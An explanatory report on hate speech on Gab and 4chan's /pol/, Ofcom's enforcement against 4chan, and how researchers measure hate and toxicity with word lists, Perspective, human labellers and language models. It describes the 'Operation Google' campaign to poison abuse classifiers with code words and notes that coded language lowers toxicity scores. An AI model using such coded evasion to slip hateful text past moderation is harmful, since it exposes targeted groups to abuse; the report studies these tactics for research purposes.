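# Hate Speech on Gab and 4chan's /pol/ Board, and Its Effects as Language-Model Training Data

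## What Gab and /pol/ are, and how language models learn from text

Gab and 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, usually written /pol/, are fringe platforms, meaning lightly moderated online communities outside the mainstream networks. Hateful posts are more common on both than on mainstream social media. Researchers have archived millions of these posts and published them as datasets. Developers have used the text to train and test language models, the systems that underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some developers used it deliberately, while others included it with everything else they had collected from the web.

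### 4chan and its "containment board"

Christopher Poole, who went by the name "moot", created 4chan in 2003, and Hiroyuki Nishimura acquired it in 2015. Hine, Onaolapo and colleagues (2016) published the first measurement study of /pol/, *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump*, and most of what follows about how the board works comes from that study. They counted 69 boards on 4chan in January 2017, each with its own subject. The site is an imageboard, so a user starts a thread by posting a message with an image attached. Others reply, with or without images, and refer to earlier posts by number. Nobody needs an account, and most people post under the default name "Anonymous".

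Each board has room for a limited number of threads. A new reply moves a thread to the top of the list, and a new thread replaces the one that has gone longest without a reply. After a set number of replies (300 on /pol/ at the time of the study), further posts no longer move a thread up, so even the most popular discussions soon disappear. The short life of threads and the anonymity of posters may both encourage hateful posting.

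4chan recruits volunteers called janitors from its users to do the everyday moderation. They can delete posts and threads but can only recommend bans, which more senior staff decide on.

Janitors moderate /pol/ lightly. Hine and colleagues describe it as a containment board, meant to keep material that is distasteful even by 4chan's standards away from the other boards. Many of its posters identified with the alt-right, a loose far-right movement that grew largely online. When the researchers tried to retrieve finished threads, about 6% were missing, and a manual check suggested that janitors had removed them for breaking the board's rules. The missing /pol/ threads had typically gathered around 20 posts before they were removed, against a median of 7 for threads that survived to the archive. One explanation the researchers offer is that lax moderation lets a borderline thread grow for some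 time before anyone decides that it has gone too far.

They also doubt that the board does much to keep abuse off other sites. Their study found evidence of "raids", in which groups of /pol/ users fill a YouTube video's comments with abuse.

/pol/ is large enough to matter as a source of text. Between 30 June and 12 September 2016, the researchers collected 8,284,823 posts in 216,783 threads, or roughly 110,000 posts a day. Users of /pol/ opened about ten times as many threads as users of the sports or international boards at nearly every hour of the week. The United States produced the most threads in total, but New Zealand, Canada, Ireland, Finland and Australia produced the most per internet user. Nearly every post was in English.

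### Gab

Gab is a social network launched in August 2016, a few months before the US presidential election, as an alternative to Twitter. Its founder and chief executive is Andrew Torba. From the start, its operators welcomed people whom Twitter and other networks had banned or suspended, often for abusive or hateful behaviour.

*What is Gab?* (Zannettou, Bradlyn and colleagues, 2018) describes how the site worked in its first year and a half. Users had accounts, followed one another and posted messages of up to 300 characters, which others could repost, quote or answer. They could also vote posts up or down, as on Reddit. An account's score was its up-votes minus its down-votes. Only accounts with a score of at least 250 could vote posts down, and they lost a point each time they did, so newcomers who disagreed with existing users had to earn up-votes from them before they could vote their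 posts down.

Gab had few rules. It banned illegal pornography, promoting terrorism, threatening other users and publishing their personal information. It allowed legal pornography if the poster labelled it, and hateful posts if they broke none of these rules. In 2017, Google and Apple both rejected Gab's mobile app from their stores over hate speech and pornography.

Zannettou and colleagues collected 22,112,812 Gab posts from 336,752 users, covering August 2016 to January 2018. They started with the most popular accounts, then repeatedly added those accounts' followers and the accounts they followed, a method that can miss users with few connections. Sign-ups peaked in November 2016, the month of the US presidential election, and in August 2017, the month of the white nationalist "Unite the Right" rally in Charlottesville. The most-followed accounts included the alt-right personality Milo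 Yiannopoulos and the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones, and the researchers noticed that nobody near the top of the list appeared to be a political opponent of these figures. Hate words were more common on Gab than on Twitter but less common than on /pol/.

The researchers concluded that free speech on Gab is "merely a shield behind which its alt-right users hide". This is a claim about users' motives, and counts of posts and followers cannot show whether it is true. The researchers also concluded from the same data that people used Gab mainly to spread and discuss news and world events.

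For anyone collecting text, the main difference between the two sites is that a Gab post belongs to an account with a history, while most /pol/ posts carry only an identifier that lasts for a single thread.

### Size, ownership and legal position in late 2026

Good figures for the present size of either platform are scarce. 4chan has told advertisers that it has more than 20 million unique visitors a month, with over 7% in the United Kingdom, its second-largest audience after the United States. Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026) reproduces these numbers from a judge's summary of what the British regulator had told the court. They are marketing figures for the whole site, so they don't show how many people read /pol/. 4chan Community Support LLC runs the site. It is a Delaware company with no establishment in the UK, according to the law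 firm Burges Salmon's *4chan challenges Ofcom’s jurisdiction under the UK’s Online Safety Act*.

Gab's operator, Gab AI Inc., is a very small business. Its *Form C-AR* (2026), the annual report that US rules require of companies that have raised money by crowdfunding, reports 2025 revenue of $1.73 million, down 10% from the year before, and a net loss of $73,094. The company had five employees.

The regulator in the 4chan case is Ofcom, which enforces the UK's Online Safety Act 2023. Ofcom's position is that the Act applies to any service with users in the UK, wherever the company sits. Since March 2025 such services have had to assess the risk that people will meet illegal content on them, and to reduce it. Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025) sets out what happened next. On 14 April 2025 Ofcom demanded a copy of 4chan's risk assessment.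 It received no reply, and on 10 June it opened an investigation. The fines so far are these:

| Date of decision | 4chan's failure | Fixed fine | Daily penalty if the failure continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 October 2025 | Ignoring two formal requests for information | £20,000 | £100, for up to 60 days |
| 19 March 2026 | No age checks to keep children from pornography | £450,000 | £500, until 1 June 2026 at the latest |
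| 19 March 2026 | No adequate assessment of the risk of illegal content | £50,000 | £200, until 1 June 2026 at the latest |
| 19 March 2026 | Nothing in the terms of service on protecting users from illegal content | £20,000 | £100, until 1 June 2026 at the latest |

The three fines of March 2026 total £520,000, the figure news reports usually give. By far the largest of the four fines concerns pornography, and the other three concern documents that 4chan did not produce. None was for a hateful post. The Act's duties on illegal content cover hateful text only where it is illegal in Britain, for instance as a racially aggravated public order offence, and much hate speech is not. Services that children are likely to use must also protect them from harmful but legal material, including abuse that targets race, religion or sex. Ofcom also set out to examine whether 4chan protects its users from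 illegal content in practice. Its case record, last updated on 21 April 2026, still lists the investigation as open.

4chan has refused to pay the fines. It had not paid the earlier ones when the March fines arrived, according to City AM's *‘Here’s a picture of a hamster’*. Ofcom later renewed its demand for the £520,000, and 4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*.

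In August 2025, 4chan and the company behind Kiwi Farms, a forum notorious for harassment, sued Ofcom in Washington, D.C. They argued that Ofcom's demands violated their First Amendment right to free speech, and asked the court to stop Ofcom from enforcing the Act against them in the United States. Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the suit on 15 September 2026. American law generally shields foreign governments and their agencies from civil suits, and Contreras held that Ofcom is such an agency (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*). The law makes an exception for commercial activity, but he found that Ofcom had been regulating, which private businesses do not ordinarily do.

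Contreras left open whether Ofcom's demands violate the First Amendment and whether Ofcom can collect its fines in the United States. He wrote that the companies were trying to "use American courts as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield". 4chan says it has no assets abroad, so Ofcom would probably have to ask an American court to enforce the fines. 4chan could then raise its free-speech objections as a defense, and American courts need not enforce foreign penalties.

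Ofcom has had little more success collecting fines from other companies. On 20 October 2026 its chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a committee of MPs that companies had paid only two of the eleven fines issued under the Act since March 2025. Tsai (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*, quotes these figures from the political site Guido Fawkes. Dawes also said that if foreign courts get in the way, Ofcom will at some point have to accept that it cannot recover the money. Byrne (2026), who is 4chan's lawyer, quotes this in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* and treats her evidence as a surrender, although her statement was conditional. Ofcom can also ask a British court to make internet providers block a site, or to make payment and advertising firms drop it. As of April 2026, its case record lists no such request against 4chan.

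Ofcom has done much less against Gab. In March 2025 it sent Gab a letter setting out the duties in the new Act and the possible fines, as it did to many other platforms. Gab's lawyers dismissed the letter as censorship and said they would refer it to the US Trade Representative and the Department of Justice, according to The Record's *UK braced for ‘free speech’ row with JD Vance*. A member of the public who later asked Ofcom for the letter said that Gab had since withdrawn from the UK. Ofcom neither confirmed nor disputed this in its reply, *Freedom of Information request* (2025), and declined to say why it had written to Gab. It appears not to have fined the company.

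### How language models learn from text

Whatever the courts decide about the live sites, copies of their old posts are already in circulation, and a language model can train on them at more than one stage. A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. A program runs the model over an enormous corpus, compares its predictions with the actual next token, and each time slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token more probable. Nobody has to mark the text as good or bad, so the model learns to predict forum insults in the same way it learns to predict recipes. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text a user types and may follow a question with an answer or with more questions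 in the same style. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as medical notes or an archive of /pol/. Post-training covers everything after pretraining that shapes how a model behaves. It includes fine-tuning on examples of good answers and learning from preferences, in which people or other models compare answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely.

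A result from a pretraining experiment does not automatically hold for fine-tuning, or the reverse. In pretraining, posts from a fringe platform are usually a tiny share of the data, and post-training follows. In fine-tuning, those posts can be the only data, and the model is trained on them last.

### Hate speech, hate words and toxicity

Studies of this text measure three different things, and headlines often run them together.

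Hate speech is text that attacks or demeans people because of a group trait such as race, religion, sex or sexual orientation. A post can be hate speech even if every word in it is ordinary, as in this invented example: "People from the northern islands are born liars, and nobody should rent to them."

A hate word is any slur on a fixed list. A post can contain a hate word without being hate speech, as when someone writes, "A man on the bus called my brother a [slur], and he came home in tears," with the slur spelled out.

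Toxicity is broader than either. It means how rude or disrespectful a text seems, and researchers usually measure it with a classifier, a program that sorts or scores texts, using scores from 0 to 1. "This is the stupidest recipe I have ever read, and you are an idiot for posting it" is toxic, but it contains no slur and attacks nobody for belonging to a group. A program that searches for hate words would miss the post about the islanders and flag the one about the brother. A toxicity classifier might well give the recipe post the highest score of the three.

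## How researchers count hateful and toxic posts

Researchers have counted hateful posts on Gab and /pol/ by matching them against lists of slurs, scoring them with classifiers, paying people to label a sample and, more recently, having language models do the labelling. Different methods can produce very different rates from the same posts. A method's errors can also make the gap between two platforms look larger or smaller than it is, which matters because most claims about fringe platforms are comparisons.

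### Word lists

One method uses a program to search every post for a list of words and report the share containing at least one. Hine and colleagues counted hate words on /pol/ this way. They had considered sentiment analysis, which sorts text into positive, neutral and negative, but about 84% of the board's posts were neutral or negative, so a negative tone could not single out the hateful ones.

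Their list came from Hatebase, an online vocabulary of slurs that internet users contributed to. Hatebase launched in 2013 in partnership with the Sentinel Project, a Canadian non-profit that helps communities at risk of mass atrocities and treats hate speech as a possible early warning of violence. According to Hatebase's *The Platform*, the vocabulary covers slurs about nationality, ethnicity, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability and class, and has data for more than 95 languages.

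Hine and colleagues started with more than 1,000 terms and removed a few clearly ambiguous ones by hand. One was "india", which is a variant of a Mexican term for people of Afro-Mexican origin but on /pol/ would mostly have matched posts about the country. They then used a program to search for the remaining terms in their various forms, so an adjective made from a slur counted as well as the slur itself.

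In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017), Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues measured how often posts that contain hate words are actually hate speech. They took a random sample of about 25,000 tweets containing terms from the Hatebase list and had at least three paid workers label each one. Only 5% of the tweets were labeled hate speech by a majority of their raters, and just 1.3% unanimously. Most raters labeled 76% offensive but not hateful, including quoted rap lyrics and everyday banter. Another 16.6% were neither, partly because the list included words such as "bird" and "charlie", which people seldom use as slurs.

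The 5% figure does not apply to /pol/, because Hine and colleagues had trimmed their list and a slur on /pol/ is more likely to be an attack than a slur on Twitter. They judged that the vast majority of the matching posts used the terms hatefully, but they based this on the general character of the board, not on a hand-labelled sample. They also acknowledged that some of the posts might be ironic. A word list counts posts by users who repeat a racist phrase to mock racists, since they may type exactly what a racist would.

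In-group slang can also obscure whom a post targets. Hatebase includes a sometimes disparaging word that Jews use for non-Jews. Posters on /pol/ use it to accuse one another of falling for Jewish "manipulation". Such posts are antisemitic, but anyone who looked up the word would conclude that they targeted non-Jews.

Word lists also go out of date. Hatebase retired its service in 2022 and left the website up as an archive. Its list will not include slurs that became popular after that, or ordinary words that users have agreed to treat as slurs.

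### Coded words and "Operation Google"

On 22 September 2016, users in a /pol/ thread proposed a plan, known as Operation Google, to disrupt software that detects abusive comments. Google had announced a machine-learning system for this purpose, and Twitter had similar plans. The users urged people to write "Google" in place of a slur for Black people and "Skype" in place of a slur for Jews, and to spread hashtags built on the new words. If the software learned to treat company names as slurs, it would start flagging harmless posts about the companies.

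Hine and colleagues were already collecting posts, so they could measure the result. On /pol/, use of "Google" rose to more than five times its normal rate that day, and use of "Skype" nearly doubled. The burst had died down by 26 September, although both words stayed somewhat more common than before. Use of the original slurs did not noticeably change, so the code words did not replace them on the board itself.

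Very little of this reached Twitter. The researchers searched a 1% sample of public tweets, about 60 million, for five of the campaign's hashtags. On 23 September, the busiest day, the most popular hashtag appeared in 5 of roughly 3 million tweets. That suggests about 500 tweets across all of Twitter that day, far fewer than readers of the press coverage might have expected. The search would have missed tweets that used the code words without a hashtag, which are hard to tell from ordinary tweets about Google.

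Coded language can still get past a filter. *Toxic Bias* (2023) cites an experiment in which researchers rewrote messages using widely known antisemitic codes, and the messages' toxicity scores fell substantially on Perspective API, a service that Google launched the year after Operation Google.

### Classifiers

Developers build a classifier by collecting texts, having people label them, and adjusting a program until its output resembles those labels. Researchers then run new posts through the classifier and count those that score above a chosen cut-off. Unlike a word list, a classifier can use the words around a slur and can flag a post that contains no slur.

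Perspective comes from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. It was free, easy to use and fast, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues (2020), in *Raiders of the Lost Kek*, used it to score 3.5 years of posts from /pol/. In January 2020 they sent the text of each post to Perspective and got back seven scores: toxicity, severe toxicity, inflammatory, profanity, insult, obscene and spam. The 2.3% of posts without text received no scores. For each type of score, the researchers reported the share of posts above 0.5, the usual cut-off.

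None of the seven scores measures hate speech, and the researchers did not include Perspective's "identity attack" score, which comes closer. Jigsaw counts a rude comment as toxic if it is likely to make people leave a discussion. It is unclear how that definition applies to a board where insults are normal and users stay for them.

The cut-off is also more arbitrary than it looks. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) explains that Jigsaw scaled the scores against a collection in which half the texts were toxic, a mix unlike that of any real forum. A score of 0.5 does not mean that half of readers would find a post toxic, or that the post is moderately toxic. Some studies use 0.7 instead, and many do not report their cut-off. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of each text, without the posts around it. A reply such as "do it again" may be a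 joke or a call for genocide depending on the post above it, but it gets the same score.

Wording also causes errors. In Jigsaw's early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. An insult scored 0.97 in English but 0.10 in Hindi. Hartmann and colleagues also cite studies in which Perspective flagged posts arguing against hate and missed hateful posts that require background knowledge to understand.

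Such problems often don't show up in published accuracy figures, because developers usually test classifiers on collections with far more hate speech than a normal day on a social network. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested classifiers on 240,000 tweets drawn at random from 21 September 2022. They used average precision, which reaches 100% when every hateful tweet scores higher than every other tweet. On English tweets, Perspective's identity-attack score achieved 58.9% on existing academic test sets and 10.1% on the random sample. Perspective still outperformed the open-source hate speech classifiers in most languages. Many of the highest-scoring tweets were offensive but not hateful, and others quoted hate speech to report or condemn it.

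One study of /pol/ shows how hard it is to know whether a classifier works there. For *Measuring Online Hate on 4chan using Pre-trained Deep Learning Models*, Bermudez-Villalva, Mehrnezhad and Toreini (2025) collected 500,000 posts, beginning in May 2024. They removed links and formatting, expanded the board's slang using their own dictionary, and ran an open classifier that assigns each post to one type of hate or to none. In its developers' tests, the classifier was 94% accurate, but its macro-F1, which gives rare types of hate as much weight as common ones, was only 0.58 out of 1.

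The researchers had no human-labelled posts from /pol/ to check the classifier against. They reported instead that its confidence scores were usually high and that it gave each post the same label every time they ran it. Neither is evidence that the labels were right, since a classifier can repeat the same mistake with a high confidence score.

### Human labelling

Researchers check classifiers and word lists against human labels, which also contain errors. To produce the labels, they write a definition, draw a sample of posts, have several people label each post, and usually keep the majority's answer.

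Researchers define hate speech differently. In *Hate of the Nation*, Davey, Miller and Guhl (2023) counted a post as "plausibly hateful" if at least one reasonable reading of it was hateful, a broad test that raises the count. Their list of protected groups covered race, national origin, disability, religion, sexual orientation, sex and gender identity, but not politics. Tonneau and colleagues included attacks on political groups, and gave "Greens are vermin" as an example of a hateful tweet. Such attacks made up to 66% of the hate speech in their German sample.

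Studies also differ on which posts about immigration they count. Davey and colleagues did not count posts that called for keeping illegal immigrants out of the country, unless the posts also dehumanised the immigrants. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, studied hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments and included "deportation rhetoric" in their definition. The same post could therefore count in one study but not the other, even if both teams applied their definitions correctly.

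People disagree even when they share a definition. Hakimi and colleagues first asked people whether a comment was anti-immigrant, and agreement was poor, at 0.175 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then asked two questions instead, whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays these groups negatively. Agreement on the combined answer, by a similar measure, rose to between 0.43 and 0.49. Most of the remaining disagreement was about the second question. One comment praised accepting people as they are, added an emoji that signalled sarcasm, and ended with a German word for a dominant national culture. The writer could have been mocking either tolerance or the people who demand assimilation.

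Majority votes help with this. An expert who relabelled 120 of the comments without seeing the first labels agreed with the majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those the first group had labelled unanimously.

High agreement between labellers can also be misleading when few posts are hateful. In the *HateDay* sample, all three labellers agreed on 93.4% of tweets, but only about 0.7% of the tweets were hateful. Most of the agreement was on tweets that were easy to label.

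Labellers' carelessness and biases add further errors. Davidson and colleagues found that workers had labelled a tweet as hate speech when it objected to a football team's name for being a slur. They suspected that the workers had skimmed it. The workers also tended to label racist and homophobic words as hateful but sexist words as merely offensive, so a classifier trained on their labels would undercount hatred of women.

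### Bias against African American English

Labelling errors affect some groups more than others. African American English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans, has its own grammar and vocabulary, including words that outsiders may take for slurs or obscenities. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, in which classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect offensive as other tweets. Labellers called a tweet offensive significantly less often when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in, so at least part of the bias came from the labelling.

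In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a classifier on each of five collections of labelled tweets. All five flagged tweets in African American English as abusive at substantially higher rates than tweets in Standard American English.

Ratings also vary with labellers' attitudes. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), labellers who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate posts in African American English as racist. Labellers' race made no difference to these ratings, contrary to the researchers' expectations.

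Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility, produce similar errors. In a 2021 study of tweets, Perspective scored many prominent American drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Such errors can distort comparisons with fringe platforms. African American English is probably more common on Twitter than on /pol/. If so, a classifier biased against it adds false alarms mainly to Twitter's total and makes the two sites look more alike than they are.

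### How errors distort comparisons

Even a classifier with no bias of this kind distorts comparisons. Its sensitivity is the share of truly hateful posts that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless posts that it flags. The rate a researcher observes is a mixture of the two:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

The classifier that Davidson and colleagues built found 61% of hateful tweets, and wrongly flagged about 5% of the merely offensive tweets and 2% of the innocuous ones. Suppose a similar classifier finds 60% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 3% of other posts, and researchers run it on 1,000 posts from each of two platforms. On one platform 10% of the posts are hateful, and on the other 2% are.

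| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly hateful posts | 100 | 20 |
| Hateful posts flagged | 60 | 12 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 27 | 29 |
| All posts flagged | 87 | 41 |
| Observed rate | 8.7% | 4.1% |

Platform A has five times as much hate speech as platform B but appears to have only about twice as much. Platform A's measured rate is slightly too low because the hateful posts the classifier misses outnumber the harmless posts it wrongly flags. Platform B's measured rate is double the true rate because it has so many harmless posts that wrongly flagging 3% of them produces more false alarms than correct detections. If 0.7% of posts were hateful, the rate Tonneau and colleagues found on Twitter, this classifier would flag 3.4%. On a site with no hate speech, it would flag 3%.

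A researcher who knows both error rates can recover the true rate by subtracting the false-positive rate from the observed rate and dividing the result by the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. For platform A, (0.087 − 0.03) ÷ 0.57 gives the true rate of 10%.

The correction requires error rates measured on each platform, which may well differ. If coded words reduced the classifier's sensitivity on platform A to 0.4, the observed rate there would be 6.7%, and a true fivefold gap would appear to be only 1.6-fold. Errors can also exaggerate a gap, for instance if a classifier flags crude but harmless posts that are much more common on one platform.

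Davey and colleagues ran one system, which combined 22 existing models, on posts from August 2022 that contained any of 334 keywords. When they checked its results by hand, 91% of the flagged posts from 4chan were plausibly hateful, compared with 71% on Twitter and 63% on Facebook and Instagram. Some difference like this is expected if hate is more common among the 4chan posts, as in the table above, where 69% of the posts flagged on platform A are hateful but only 29% of those flagged on platform B. Hate on 4chan was also less ambiguous, which would make it easier to classify. Because Davey and colleagues had collected posts by keyword, they could not measure how much hate speech they had missed, and they warned readers not to use their counts to compare platforms.

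### Language models as labellers

Human labelling is slow, expensive and unpleasant. Researchers can instead give a language model a definition and a post, and ask for a label. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-5-mini gave the same label as people to 86.4% of about 7,800 texts. It flagged 92% of the texts that people had called hateful, and people agreed with 82% of its flags. But other language models had written the texts, and their prose may be easier to classify than forum slang.

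Smaller models can be far less accurate, and they do not all err in the same direction. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three small open models label 500 tweets. People had labeled 43% of the tweets hateful, while Mistral labeled 75.2% hateful and Qwen 70.6%. Rewording the instructions did not fix the problem, and Mistral's estimate never fell below 65%.

The third model, Zephyr, gave the correct figure of 43.0% only because its errors happened to cancel out. It missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others. With the same error rates, it would report 26% on a forum where 5% of posts were hateful, so a labeller that gets the total right on one collection can be badly wrong on another.

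Hakimi and colleagues tested larger and newer models on their TikTok comments. GPT-5.2 labelled 30.2% of the comments anti-immigrant when asked a single question, and 21.8% when asked the two questions the researchers had given to people. In the sample that people also labelled, people confirmed 49% of the model's positive labels under the single question and 61% under the two questions. The gap was largest for comments about border control, which GPT-5.2 flagged at a rate 49 percentage points higher than people did. A similar error would inflate the count on any forum where users often argue about immigration.

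The model's labels were still useful for training. Hakimi and colleagues trained small classifiers on 3,800 human labels, which cost $316, and on 24,774 labels from GPT-5.2, which cost $28. The GPT-5.2 labels gave better results with three of the four small models. Many imperfect labels can train a classifier well, but the share of posts labeled hateful may still be an unreliable estimate of how common hate speech is. None of these three studies tested a model on posts from Gab or /pol/.

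### What relying on Perspective did to the research

Researchers will soon have to replace Perspective. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as the service's last day and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and there is less demand for a separate tool of this kind.

Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. In 83 of them, researchers tested Perspective or compared other classifiers with it. In 50 they used it to measure online discussion, in 29 to filter training text, and in 61 to evaluate language models. The other 18 were critiques.

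Many of the papers drew conclusions that a toxicity score cannot support. Some researchers asked about hate speech or political incivility but measured toxicity, and never mentioned the difference, which can be large. When another team compared Perspective's scores with human judgements of incivility in tweets by members of Congress, the best F1 at any cut-off was 0.33, where 1 means no missed posts and no false alarms.

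Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without letting users keep using an older version, so the same text could get different scores in different years. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored a standard set of prompts for testing language models. About 10,000 prompts no longer counted as toxic, while 232 others now did. Rescoring the same answers from the 37 language models in a well-known benchmark changed the models' ranking.

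Hartmann and colleagues' most serious criticism is of researchers and developers who used Perspective to label training data, remove high-scoring text from pretraining corpora, and then grade the finished models. If Perspective wrongly scores African American English as toxic, the filter removes some of that dialect from the training text. The model then gets less practice with it, and a test based on Perspective does not reveal the gap. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed published work rather than running a new experiment, so they did not measure how large the effect is. They also point out that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published more about it than its competitors did about their tools.

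The obvious replacements for Perspective have some of the same weaknesses. Detoxify, an open classifier that Bermudez-Villalva and colleagues also ran on their /pol/ posts, was trained on data released by Jigsaw, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the model behind it, as Jigsaw did. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts so that others can compare new tools with it. The scores that Papasavva and colleagues attached to their /pol/ posts will also remain available, but after December nobody will be able to score newer posts with Perspective to see whether the board has changed.

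## How much hate the platforms carry compared with mainstream social media

Posts on /pol/ in 2016 were more than five times as likely as tweets to contain a hate word, and posts on Gab between 2016 and early 2018 were more than twice as likely. Gab's rate of toxicity was somewhat less than twice Twitter's. Most of these measurements are old. Those for Gab stop in October 2018, and those for Twitter end soon after October 2022, when Elon Musk bought the site (now X).

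### Hate words

Hine and colleagues found at least one word from their list in 12% of the 8.3 million /pol/ posts they collected in the summer of 2016. The rate was lower on two 4chan boards with stricter moderation, at 7.3% on the international board, /int/, and 6.3% on the sports board, /sp/. The rate was 2.2% for the 60 million tweets they searched from that September and October.

The rate on /pol/ was about double that of 4chan's sports board, whose rate was nearly three times Twitter's. Part of the gap between /pol/ and Twitter therefore comes from how people talk on 4chan in general.

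Each /pol/ post carries a flag based on the user's internet address. For most of the 239 countries and territories in the data, between 8% and 12% of posts contained a hate word, so no single country accounts for the board's overall 12%. The share ranged from about 4% for Indonesia and some Arab countries to about 30% for China, the Bahamas and Cyprus. These extremes are less reliable, because users can disguise their location and more than half of the flags appeared on fewer than 1,000 posts.

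Zannettou and colleagues used the same word list on 22.1 million Gab posts and found a hate word in 5.4% of them. That is 2.4 times the rate on Twitter, less than half the rate on /pol/, and slightly below the rate on 4chan's sports board.

The mix of languages in the Twitter sample probably exaggerates these gaps. Nearly every /pol/ post was in English, but the tweets were a sample of all public tweets, many of which were in other languages. The list of hate terms included words from around the world, but it may have covered some languages poorly. If it missed the slurs in half of the tweets, the rate in the other half would be 4.4%, and the rate on /pol/ would be 2.7 times as high instead of 5.5 times.

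The other feature is post length. Twitter limited posts to 140 characters in 2016, while Gab allowed 300 and /pol/ allowed even more. Longer posts have more words, so they are more likely to include one on the list.

A third problem is that counting hate words may understate the gap in hate speech between /pol/ and Twitter, because a slur on /pol/ is probably more often an attack.

### Toxicity scores

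Papasavva and colleagues used Perspective to score /pol/ posts from June 2016 to November 2019. They found that 37% of the posts scored above 0.5 for toxicity and 27% did for severe toxicity, a measure that is less sensitive to friendly swearing. The share above 0.5 was 36% for inflammatory language, 35% for insults, 33% for profanity and 30% for obscenity.

Many toxic posts don't attack anyone for belonging to a group, and the 37% figure would change with a different cut-off. The gap between the 37% and the 12% therefore doesn't mean that the word list missed two-thirds of the hate on /pol/.

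The share of Gab posts rated toxic depends heavily on the cut-off. In *Inside the Right-Leaning Echo Chambers*, Lima, Reis and colleagues (2018) ran Perspective on 982,875 Gab posts collected in August 2017. About 8.6% scored 0.7 or higher, and 2.4% scored above 0.9. Another team got 13% with a cut-off of 0.6, but its sample was also different. It was larger, and Lima and colleagues had left out reposts, quotes and any post that its author had not filed under a category such as news or humour.

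The 13% comes from *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time* by Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues (2024), the broadest comparison of this kind. They used Perspective, with a cut-off of 0.6, to classify about 500 million comments from eight platforms, the oldest from 1989. Depending on the topic, 7% to 8% of comments were toxic on Twitter, 4% to 6% on Facebook, and 4% to 7% on YouTube. Reddit ranged from 1% in science discussions to 9% in news.

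The Gab sample covered the site's general feed, while the others came from discussions of particular topics. Comparing only news discussions removes some of that difference. The toxic share in news discussions was 19% on Voat, a lightly moderated imitation of Reddit that closed in December 2020, compared with 9% on Reddit, 7% on both Twitter and YouTube, and 6% on Facebook.

Lightly moderated platforms are not always highly toxic. Avalle and colleagues class Usenet, a network of discussion groups older than the web, as unmoderated. Only 5% to 9% of its comments between 1989 and 2005 were toxic, about the same share as on Twitter decades later. On the messaging service Telegram, 12% of comments in conspiracy discussions were toxic, but only 2% in news discussions.

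The toxicity is spread across many users rather than coming mostly from a few. Most active users had written at least one toxic comment, and extremely toxic users made up between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 of the users in each dataset.

Researchers can usually count only the comments that moderators have left online. Because mainstream platforms remove some of their worst comments, the measured rates of hate speech probably exaggerate the difference between their users and those of fringe platforms. For anyone collecting text to train a model, the rate among the remaining comments is the relevant one.

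Avalle and colleagues did not include 4chan, but it can be compared indirectly through Voat. *Is it a Qoincidence?* (Papasavva, Blackburn and colleagues, 2021) scored Voat posts from May to October 2020. In four general-discussion groups, 39.9% of posts scored above 0.5 for toxicity and 28.2% for severe toxicity, both close to the figures for /pol/. If /pol/ also resembled Voat's news and politics groups at a cut-off of 0.6, about 19% of its posts would count as toxic, roughly two and a half times the rate on Twitter. This is a rough estimate, because the samples cover different years and Jigsaw kept retraining Perspective. The gap in toxicity is plausibly smaller than the gap in hate words, since people insult one another on every platform but use slurs much less on mainstream ones.

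The same researchers scored a fifth Voat group, which was for followers of QAnon, the conspiracy theory that a satanic paedophile ring controls governments and that Donald Trump is fighting it. Only 23.3% of its posts scored above 0.5 for toxicity, and 13.7% for severe toxicity. They suggest that this group concentrated on the supposed conspiracy, while racism was more typical of Voat's general discussions. A group with low scores can still be harmful. The FBI had described QAnon as a domestic terror threat, and a user can accuse a politician of abusing children without using rude words.

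### Classifiers and human readers

Bermudez-Villalva and colleagues ran a hate speech classifier on about 477,000 /pol/ posts, which they began collecting in May 2024, and it labelled 11.2% of them hateful. The 2016 figure was similar, at 12%, but it was based on counting slurs, so the similarity does not show that the board stayed the same.

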